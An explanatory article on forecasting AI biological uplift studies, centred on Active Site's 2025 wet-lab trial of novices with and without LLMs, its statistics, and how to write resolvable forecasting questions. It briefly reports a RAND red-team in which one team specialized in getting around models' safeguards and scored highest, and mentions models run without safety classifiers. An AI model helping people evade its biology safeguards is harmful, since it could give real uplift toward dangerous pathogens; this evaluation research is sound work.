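# Forecasting the Results of AI Biological Uplift Studies Before They Are Known

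## What an uplift study measures and why its result is forecast in advance

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task when they can use an AI system than when they have only other resources, usually the internet. In biology, these systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The worry is that these models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. In 2025, researchers asked forecasters and biologists to predict the result of one such study before anyone knew it, and later compared the predictions with the actual result.

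### The terms

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than a comparison group does without it. If novices with a chatbot answer 40 percent of a set of questions correctly and a comparison group with a search engine answers 30 percent correctly, the uplift is ten percentage points. Calculating it requires both scores. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise that had no comparison group. Small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to try to plan a biological attack, and the organizers concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Since no group worked with the internet alone, the exercise could not show how much the students could have found without a chatbot.

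A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to groups at random. If they could choose, the more capable ones might all pick the chatbot, and their success would look like an effect of the chatbot. In its 2025 trial, the nonprofit Active Site used a computer to randomly assign 77 participants to the LLM arm, which had LLMs and the internet, and 76 to the internet arm (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

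In a red-team study, participants play the attacker and write plans, which experts grade. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran one with 45 people, some of whom had an LLM as well as the internet. Peppin and colleagues report that the plans made with an LLM did not score significantly higher.

Someone growing cells in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological materials, can know the right step and still contaminate the dish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this to the difference between memorizing a driver's manual and driving. The gap between knowing and doing can be wide. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight groups of biology problems at a computer, and those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.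 In Active Site's trial, participants used models of the same generation for different tasks in a wet lab, and the main outcome showed no significant difference.

Both studies recruited novices, people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but the word has no fixed threshold. Hong and colleagues admitted anyone with at most two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported backgrounds, and ten of their 57 participants came from non-science subjects such as English and philosophy. A forecaster who pictures a philosophy student will therefore give a different number from one who pictures a biology undergraduate, even if they agree about AI.

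A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts, such as someone who has outperformed most other forecasters on years of questions about elections and wars but may know no virology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put questions about the Active Site trial to 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology. Resolution means settling a question using a source and a rule fixed beforehand. For example, "What percentage of the internet arm will complete all three core tasks?" resolves to the percentage that the trial reports. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they call 20 percent likely will happen. Measuring calibration takes many questions, and a single trial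 supplies few.

### Claims that time tests slowly

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues made the sceptics' case, judging the research on AI and biological risk to be "nascent, often speculative in nature", with immature methods that were often hard to inspect. At that point, the studies that used internet access as the comparison had found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail for outsiders to assess the result. Peppin and colleagues also objected that gathering information is an early stage of any attack, and that nobody had studied how better information affects the later stages.

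Better studies can address these complaints about method, and to some extent they have. The result of Zhang and colleagues is large and statistically significant, which ends the run of null results on written tasks. The effect of LLMs on laboratory work remained an open question. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the tests that AI companies run and found no strong evidence in them that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It thought physical uplift studies would probably be needed to settle the matter, but still considered Anthropic largely justified in tightening its precautions. So people who disagreed about the danger could agree on what kind of measurement would count.

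A harsher criticism is that the claims cannot be tested at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of the argument that AI will cause human extinction, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it in a recent book, and not of claims about biology. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering critics who say that their own work will destroy the world. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that a probability has no authority of its own and that one has to ask for the evidence behind it. Kapoor also co-wrote the 2024 review.

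A forecast of a human-caused epidemic can be tested against events, but the test could take decades. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if LLMs gained certain capabilities. Suppose LLMs do gain them, and someone insists that the risk is still 0.3 percent. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* years without an epidemic is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten years without one are then 97 percent likely at the lower figure and 86 percent likely at the higher, which favors the lower by only about 1.13 to 1. It would take nearly sixty such years to favor it by two to one. The epidemic everyone is trying to prevent would provide quicker evidence, favoring the higher figure by five to one.

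Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, too few to show whether lack of knowledge holds attackers back. Older expert forecasts are not much help either. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single forecast of 50 percent is about equally consistent with an attack and with no attack, so the outcome reveals little about the forecast's accuracy.

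Meanwhile, governments have to act. The possibility of an AI-made pathogen affects every debate in Washington and the industry about how to review new models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The timescale of an uplift trial is closer to that of government decisions. Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks, and its results came out less than six months after the last session.

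### Why predict first

A trial can answer its question without a forecast, and the argument for collecting forecasts comes from social science. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019), published in *Science*, points out that researchers judge a new result by how surprising it is, yet keep no systematic record of what they believed before. DellaVigna and Pope had already collected such a record for *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), in which 208 academic experts forecast how well 15 different incentives would motivate people to work at a task.

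People's memories of what they expected a study to find are a poor substitute for forecasts recorded in advance. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War and presented a list of false findings, each with a ready explanation. One was that southerners had coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands because they were used to hot weather. He then revealed that every finding on the list was false, and added that readers would have called the true results obvious too. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes this as an early lesson in hindsight bias. In Times Higher Education's *Prediction markets offered as boost to science integrity*, Stefano DellaVigna says academics go "in a split second" from finding a paper interesting to thinking they already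 knew its result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes two readings of the Active Site trial's null result. Some people took it as confirmation that novices lack hands-on know-how that no text can supply, while others took it to mean only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Both readings fit the result, but they imply different results for the next trial, where a better chatbot should change little if the first is right and a good deal if the second is. A dated forecast of that trial would commit each side to its reading, which more argument about the old trial will not do.

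A numerical forecast can also be proved wrong. A forecast that 30 percent of the LLM arm will finish is wrong if only 5 percent do, whereas the claim that "AI could help novices make viruses" is compatible with nearly any trial result, because a later model might still help them. A sceptic also has to say how small an effect he expects. Asking for a separate forecast for each arm can show that a forecaster was right about what AI adds but wrong about what people manage without it, which a question about "the danger" would not show. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for the AI evaluation organization METR that experts had disagreed sharply about how well novices would do in the first place.

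Forecasts collected in advance also help readers tell which null results are informative. Journals dislike null results, and DellaVigna and colleagues suggest comparing a result with the average expert prediction as well as with zero. Suppose that 10 percent of a comparison group succeed, that experts expected 30 percent to succeed with AI, and that the trial measures 12 percent, with a margin of uncertainty from 6 to 20. The trial has not shown that AI helps, because 10 lies inside the margin, but it has shown that the experts' average forecast was too high, because 30 lies outside. A smaller trial, with a margin from 3 to 35, would have ruled out neither figure, and its null result would mostly reflect its size.

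Marc Winokur, replying online to a post about the *Science* article, said people accepted the findings of a randomized child welfare trial in Colorado more readily because expectations had been recorded beforehand. Officials had expected that a new approach would not make children less safe, while other interested parties had expected that it would. The trial found no difference in safety.

The last reason to forecast a result is to limit bias in how people interpret it. Eva Vivalt, writing in The Conversation, reports that when she and Aidan Coville collected forecasts from policymakers and then showed them research results, the policymakers paid more attention to good news than to bad and ignored the uncertainty in both. One remedy is to ask people beforehand how different results would change their views. Parry and colleagues did this with respondents' estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

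A forecaster's current risk estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by the probability of each result. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an outbreak at 1 percent, thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a trial will find large uplift, and would then raise the risk estimate to 2.5 percent. Then 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × *x* = 1, so *x* is 0.5, and the forecaster must halve the estimate if the trial does not find large uplift. Someone who would raise their estimate after a positive result but leave it unchanged after a negative one is being inconsistent, and this is much easier to see before the result is known than after.

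DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt built the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for collecting forecasts of research results. Researchers post a survey of five to fifteen minutes, and forecasters answer without seeing one another's predictions, unlike traders in a prediction market, who can see what the others think. The platform now also covers subjects outside the social sciences. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, used it to collect forecasts of their own trial until March 15, 2026, and offered payment for answers close enough to the actual result. Their trial tests whether reviewers with close knowledge of a biomedical topic predict the outcomes of research projects better than reviewers from the same field who know the topic less well, which is nearly the same question as whom to ask for forecasts of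 an uplift study.

### One link in the chain

A wet-lab trial tests only part of a claim about catastrophe. Righetti's simple model of attacks by lone individuals or very small groups combines the number of people with the necessary resources, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. An uplift trial bears on the share who could make the virus.

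In one of Righetti's scenarios, a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps with planning attacks. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, but his 90 percent range around the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. Because the scenario takes the laboratory result as given, this spread comes from everything the trial does not measure.

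Even for the laboratory link, a trial covers less than a real attack would require. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also novices. Whether AI helps teams of experts is a separate question, which METR expects will require trials that are considerably harder to run. A forecaster could therefore be right about the trial's result and wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of an epidemic, or the reverse.

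## The 2025 wet-lab trial and its result

Active Site's trial tested the laboratory step in that chain. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology. A team of four worked on the project for more than a year. METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading written tests of AI models' biology skills.

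### The participants and the two arms

The researchers recruited adults around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and paid them by the hour. Most were undergraduates in science or engineering. They had little laboratory experience, with median scores of 3 in the internet arm and 4 in the LLM arm on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end scored about 115, which is higher than about five in six people in the general population, where the average is 100. People with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference.

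All participants took a four-hour introduction to LLMs before learning which arm they would be in. An independent statistician then assigned them using a program that took random numbers from a public source at times fixed in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody rearranged the groups.

Participants in the internet arm could use search engines, YouTube, research databases and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked their access to all known LLM tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. The LLM arm also had the leading models of three companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. This arm got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work relied on the older models. The models ran without safety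 classifiers, the filters that companies use to detect and block dangerous requests. Otherwise, a poor result might have reflected blocked answers rather than the models' limits.

Neither arm could ask other people for help or study the tasks at home. Participants seem to have followed the rules. Of the 69 people in the internet arm who answered a question about LLM use at the end, 65 said they had never used one during the study, two said once and two said occasionally.

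Participants knew which arm they were in, because chatbot access could not be hidden from them, but the people who assessed their work did not. The assessors received coded samples from both arms, mixed together. The researchers publicly registered their main outcome before the participants started, and registered a detailed analysis plan while still blind to the arms.

After the last session, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production because they had given participants too little material to realistically meet the original one. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to very few successes. Both changes came before anyone had matched results to arms, so the researchers could not have chosen them to favor one arm.

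One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of large AI developers, which have an interest in the result. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The registered plan and the blind assessment protect against funder influence better than that assurance does.

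### Five tasks, three of them core

The warm-up task was micropipetting, or accurately measuring very small amounts of liquid. Three core tasks followed. In cell culture, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing over several generations. In molecular cloning, they assembled pieces of DNA, and in virus production, they used human cells to make a virus. The last task, RNA quantification, was to measure how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contained. The staff gave no technical instruction, so participants had to work out which procedure to follow and what to request.

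The virus was adeno-associated virus, which cannot multiply by itself. Active Site says this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so even a participant who completed every task had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus.

The primary outcome, which the researchers set in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They chose it because building a virus from scratch requires all three skills. The standard is demanding, since a participant with an independent 50% chance of completing each task would complete all three only one time in eight.

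### The main result

In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet arm. The risk ratio, the LLM arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, was 0.79. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with LLMs having cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it by a factor of more than two and a half. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the LLM arm about three times in four.

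The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not prove that LLMs had no effect, let alone that they made participants less likely to succeed. One more success in the LLM arm would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have made the LLM arm's rate higher.

The result rules out a large effect. The designers chose a sample size that could detect an increase from about 19 percent to 40 percent, and the upper bound on the gain was about 7 percentage points. The trial had less power to detect smaller effects because so few people succeeded in either arm. The researchers later calculated that a trial of this size with this base rate had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and at rates this low a doubling of the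 odds nearly doubles the rate.) So if LLMs had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do all three tasks, the trial would probably have missed it.

### Results for each task

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks:

| Task | LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
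| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect, but the cell culture interval barely does. The P value for cell culture, the probability of an advantage at least this large if LLMs made no difference, was 0.059, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

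That figure comes from the full analysis set, which counts everyone the researchers randomly assigned, including people who dropped out. The researchers also analyzed a per-protocol set of 64 people from each arm. It included only participants who had used their assigned resources and had either attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. In this set, the gap in cell culture grew from 14 to 17 percentage points, with an interval from 1.5 to 32, and the P value fell to a significant 0.025.

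The analysis of all participants is more reliable than the per-protocol analysis, because the people who finish one arm may differ from those who finish the other. The risk of bias from this seems small here, since the per-protocol rule removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other.

A second reason for doubt is that testing five tasks gives five chances of a significant result by luck. A common correction would lower the significance threshold for each task from 0.05 to 0.01, and even the per-protocol p-value is above that. The researchers chose not to correct because, they argued, each task measures a distinct skill. That argument is fair if the question is about cell culture in particular, but it is weak if someone picks cell culture because it had the best result.

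Two other measures favor the LLM arm on this task. Half of the LLM arm had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 in the internet arm, and the median number of attempts was three rather than four. These differences make it more plausible that the models helped somewhat with growing cells, though they are not independent confirmation because they describe the same people doing the same task.

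### Partial progress

Most participants failed most of the harder tasks, so the researchers also looked at how far each person got before stopping. Active Site divides the tasks into 17 steps and reports that the LLM arm had the higher completion rate at 16 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning.

The result of 16 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few more persistent people in one arm would raise its rate at every step. A better measure is the researchers' estimate, for each task, of the probability that LLMs helped people get further. These estimates ranged from 81 to 96 percent, where 50 percent would mean no evidence either way, so they suggest that LLMs helped but are well short of conclusive.

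The formal milestones, which the researchers had defined as markers of partial success, are less uniform. In cell culture 75 percent of the LLM arm reached the milestone, against 64 percent of the internet arm. In molecular cloning it was 29 against 24 percent, and in RNA quantification 18 against 9. For virus production there was no gap, with ten people in each arm reaching it. (This milestone measured something different from the final standard and turned out to be harder to meet.)

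Rodriguez and colleagues later found a problem with the data on one cloning step. The researchers had recorded 56 people in the LLM arm as requesting the correct materials, but the reanalysis of participants' laboratory notebooks found that many of them had also requested incorrect materials and then used those. By their count, only 29 people in the LLM arm made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. This doesn't change the final success rates, which were based on what participants produced. But requesting the correct materials was a weaker sign of progress than it appeared, and comparing the arms at that step would require correcting the counts for both.

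### The pooled estimates

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and treats the effects of LLMs on the different tasks as related but not identical, so the estimate for a task with few successes depends partly on data from the tasks with many.

For a typical task, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. Its upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, and Active Site gives the range as 0.69 to 2.4. The best guess is that novices with LLMs succeeded about a third to two-fifths more often, but no effect or a small negative effect remains possible.

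The ratio for the core tasks is above 1 here, compared with 0.79 in the main result, because the pooling brings in evidence from tasks where the LLM arm was ahead. The pooling assumes that help with one laboratory skill is evidence of help with another. That is easy to accept for cell culture and virus production, which both involve handling living cells. It is harder to accept for cloning, where the LLM arm came out slightly behind and part of the work is done at a computer. The researchers also had not registered this estimate as their main test, so it should count for less than the primary outcome in judging whether LLMs helped, although it is probably the better guess at how much.

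### How both results can be true

If LLMs make a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, and the true rate without them is the 6.6 percent seen in the internet arm, the rate with LLMs would be 9.2 percent, or about seven people in 77. Chance would still produce four or fewer, as few as the trial observed, about one time in seven. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit. Such a benefit is easier to detect in the individual tasks because more people completed them. In cell culture, 95 participants succeeded, compared with nine for the full set, and the interval is far narrower.

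Cloning is another, more specific reason. In the LLM arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 12 at cloning, compared with 9 and 14 in the internet arm. Nobody could complete all three core tasks without cloning, so an advantage in the other two had little chance to appear in the primary outcome. Of the 14 people in the LLM arm who produced the virus, 10 did not complete all three tasks.

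The successes were also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, one would expect about two people in each arm to manage both. At least five did so in the internet arm and at least four in the LLM arm. The primary outcome therefore depended heavily on how many unusually able people were assigned to each arm by chance. Random assignment evens this out in a large trial, but it can't be relied on to do so when there are only nine successes.

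### What the design left out

The trial was easier than a real project in some respects. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they simplified the cloning task. They also kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried the product of one into the next. Someone who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production with supplied materials. This was partly a safety measure, since the separate pieces could not combine into anything harmful. But it means that the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could run a whole project from beginning to end, and the researchers warn against drawing that conclusion.

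In other respects it was harder. Participants had 156 hours in all, could not consult anyone, and were not supposed to think about the problem outside the building, whereas a determined person could take months. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. They may underestimate it, partly because the results depend on participants' skill with the models as well as the models' ability, and many novices may be slow to learn how to use them well. Other people could also spend months building tools that make a model more useful, and an eight-week trial ends before that happens.

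The researchers say they cannot cleanly separate the effect of LLMs on individual tasks from the effects of timing and choice, because participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened only after they had passed others, and RNA quantification became available only at session 23. Someone who finished cell culture two weeks sooner, for instance, had two more weeks for virus production, so the LLM arm's lead in virus production may partly come from time saved earlier rather than better advice about viruses. The distinction hardly matters to someone trying to make a virus, but it does matter for predicting how much LLMs would help with virus production alone.

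The low success rate in both arms limits the trial's statistical power. Active Site attributes the low rate to hard tasks, a short schedule and inexperienced participants. The rate is also useful because nobody previously had a comparable measurement of how many novices could do this work with only the internet, and METR counts that baseline among the trial's main benefits. If a later trial finds that LLMs add 15 percentage points, that gain would more than triple a base rate of 6.6 percent but raise a base rate of 50 percent by less than a third.

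## Turning an uplift study into questions that can be settled

Whoever writes a forecasting question about an uplift study has to specify the task, the participants and the statistical test before the data come in. Otherwise, careful readers of the same results can disagree about the answer. In the summer of 2025, for example, a forecaster might reasonably have asked about the Active Site trial, "Will LLMs give novices significant uplift in the lab?" Without misreading the paper, one reader could answer no because the LLM arm came out slightly behind on the three core tasks together, while another could answer yes because it had a significant lead in cell culture among participants who kept up their attendance.

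### People, models and comparison group

The simplest way to define a novice is to copy the trial's admission rule, but very different groups can satisfy the same rule. Of Hong and colleagues' participants, 18 percent came from the humanities and other non-science subjects, but a group made up entirely of philosophers would also have met the rule. If recruitment has finished, forecasters should see the actual mix. If it hasn't, the question writer can state the target mix and specify that the question stands whatever mix the recruiters achieve.

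The models are harder to specify in advance because they change while a trial is running. METR counted four new frontier model launches during the eight weeks, and the LLM arm received two new releases partway through. A question that listed specific models would have stopped matching the trial on day 28. It is safer to refer to whatever models the trial supplies, including later additions, and let forecasters predict what those will be. METR has also suggested a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. A question about that kind of trial would also need a date range.

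Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial that nobody has planned yet, a repeat with the same design, tasks and sample size but updated LLMs. "Updated" is vague, so forecasters need to know at least what year the LLMs are from. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments for the cloning task with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones.

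Even an exact version number can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical researchers must apply for Mythos. A trial that used Fable would partly measure the effect of the safeguards, so a forecasting question has to give the product name and say whether the safeguards are on.

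The comparison group needs a rule too, because some of its members may use AI despite the restrictions. Active Site's firewalls could not rule this out, and neither could Zhang and colleagues' instruction to switch to a search tab without AI summaries. The cleanest rule is to count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the Active Site trial, leaving out the four people who admitted to some AI use did not change any of the conclusions.

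### Which result settles the question

Whether the cell culture result counts as significant depends on the choice of statistical test, a detail most forecasters would never think to ask about. The researchers first registered a z-test, which works well when there are plenty of successes, and later replaced it with Fisher's exact test. The switch was plainly right for the primary outcome, which had nine successes. For cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, either test would have been defensible. The z-test P values below come from applying the test's standard form to the published counts, and "yes" means significant.

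| Participants counted | Fisher's exact test (used) | z-test (first registered) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 0.059, no | 0.042, yes |
| Per-protocol set | 0.025, yes | 0.016, yes |

A question written properly in June 2025, citing the registered test and counting all participants, would have had to be settled as "yes", but the analysis in the published paper gives "no" from the same data. Forecasters would therefore have gained or lost credit for reasons unrelated to what they knew about AI or cell culture.

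The researchers also changed three success standards. They added an easier standard for the warm-up task on day 2 so that people who failed it could move on, and they loosened the cloning milestone before anyone submitted a sample. Later, they cut the virus standard to a fifth of the original amount. They made all three changes for practical reasons and without knowing who was in which arm.

That kind of blinding protects the comparison between the arms. It gives less protection to a forecast of how many people will succeed, because staff who see that almost nobody is passing can lower the standard for everyone. A forecaster who had read the original virus standard and predicted very few successes was predicting a harder task than the one the researchers eventually scored. It is best to tell forecasters about any change and let them revise. Where that isn't possible, the question can be resolved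 by the study's final standards if the researchers set them before unblinding, and voided if they changed them afterwards.

A question also has to name the document that will settle it. Active Site's public summary reports that the LLM arm led at 16 of 17 steps, while the scientific paper reports 21 of 22 because it divides the tasks more finely. A question about the number of steps would therefore have two correct answers. Documents can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanied their release, came out on June 9 and had a list of corrections by June 11. The corrections were mostly small, but a question that depends on one figure should specify whether the first version or a corrected one counts.

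The question's deadline also has to allow time for publication. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but the paper is dated February 18, 2026. A deadline at the end of 2025 might have seemed generous, but it would have passed seven weeks before the paper's date.

If no result appears by the deadline, the question should be void. If a missing result counted as "no", forecasters with different opinions could give the same answer, and nobody could tell their opinions apart. A forecaster who thinks that a trial has a 70 percent chance of appearing and, if it appears, a 40 percent chance of finding a gain should answer 28 percent. Someone who is certain the trial will appear, but is more doubtful about AI, might also answer 28 percent.

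### Two rates instead of a verdict

Even if "significant" is defined precisely, whether a study finds significant uplift depends on its sample size as well as on how much AI helps. Suppose LLMs double the share of novices who succeed at some task, from 10 to 20 percent. By the usual approximation for a one-sided test, a trial with 30 people in each arm has about a 29 percent chance of finding a significant difference. With 75 in each arm the chance is about 53 percent, and with 300 it is about 96 percent. Forecasters would therefore have to give very different answers for the three trials even if they knew the effect exactly, and they could do fairly well without knowing anything about AI by looking up the sample size.

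Asking for the success rate in each arm avoids this, and it also reveals errors that a single measure of uplift would hide. To choose their sample size, the Active Site researchers assumed that 42 percent of the internet arm and 63 percent of the LLM arm would succeed at virus production. The actual rates were 12 and 18 percent, so they had overestimated success in both arms by a factor of about three and a half. Their forecast would still have looked almost perfect on a question about the ratio of the two rates, which was about 1.5 in both the plan and the result. A question about the difference would have shown an error, since they had assumed 21 percentage points and the trial found 6.

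They made a different mistake on cloning, where they overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much LLMs would help. They assumed success rates of 58.5 and 85.5 percent, but the trial found 18 and 16 percent.

Stating both rates also lets readers calculate whichever measure they need. Righetti's model of bioterrorism measures uplift as a rise in percentage points, because the model depends on how many more people could make a virus. Researchers more often quote a ratio. An increase from 1 to 5 percent and an increase from 5 to 25 percent are both fivefold, but the second adds five times as many capable people. Readers can't recover the two rates from the ratio alone.

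A forecaster should give a range for each rate as well as a best guess. Even someone who knew that 10 percent of all such novices would succeed should expect anywhere from about 4 to 17 percent in a group of 76, by chance alone. It is also worth asking for a separate forecast of the gap between the two arms, because the ranges for each arm don't show how uncertain the forecaster is about the gap. Someone who has no idea whether 5 or 30 percent of novices can do the work, but is confident that chatbots add little, could give the same two ranges as someone who is unsure about both.

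Put together, a usable question about the trial is rather long:

> What percentage of all participants randomly assigned to the LLM arm of Active Site's summer 2025 trial, including those who drop out, will complete all three core tasks? Participants use whatever models the trial supplies, including later additions. The success standards are those in force at unblinding, when the researchers learn who was in which arm. The answer is the figure in the first scientific paper on the trial. The question is void if no paper appears by December 31, 2026, or if the researchers change a standard after unblinding.

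The paper gives an unambiguous answer of 5.2 percent, and 6.6 percent for the matching question about the internet arm.

### Uplift studies without recorded forecasts

General searches turn up published advance forecasts only for the Active Site trial, though obscure predictions of other studies may exist. Several other studies could have settled good forecasting questions, but for most of them a carelessly written question would have failed to settle properly.

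The oldest studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from the first years of chatbots. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team study in which small teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two LLMs. Experts graded each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. The trade site AI CERTs reports that plans made with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a P value of 0.64. If the P value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the margin of uncertainty was about one point in either direction, so the study could have missed a real gain of half a point.

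The average also hides a difference between the models. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. "Will teams with an LLM write better plans?" would settle as yes for one model and no for the other, although neither difference was significant. Another team, which specialized in getting around the models' safeguards, reportedly achieved the highest score. One team is little evidence, but a question about the best plan might have been more useful than one about the average, because an attack would take only one competent group.

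In its abstract, RAND states that LLMs "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The researchers measured scores, and risk depends on much else. A question settled by that sentence would have had the same answer as one settled by the scores, but only by luck, so forecasters should insist on using the scores.

OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, was larger. It compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet, using 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Graders scored their answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts gained more on both measures, but the results are too uncertain to show that experts really benefit more. A forecasting question about which group would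 gain more would have tested the idea, which many people would have guessed, that beginners gain most from a chatbot. The two studies also tested slightly different kinds of "LLMs", since OpenAI's participants had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, while RAND's teams used public versions that sometimes refused to help.

The Los Alamos pilot moved from paper to the laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Their task was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Each could try twice, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers report success in three ways:

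| Measure of success | Internet | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Depending on the row, ChatGPT tripled the success rate, raised it by a third or raised it by half. The methods section defines success as the confirmed product, which would settle a carefully written question. The results section would be harder to use because its text mentions one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, while the totals and individual records require two.

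With five people in each group, the groups had to differ by at least four successes to reach significance, even on a one-sided test. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on formal significance tests and aim for detailed description of how people use AI. Such description is informative. For example, an earlier voice-and-video version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one, which was part of the reason the team switched to o1. But description alone would give forecasters no result to check their predictions against. The success counts can still settle a question, provided that nobody treats them as precise.

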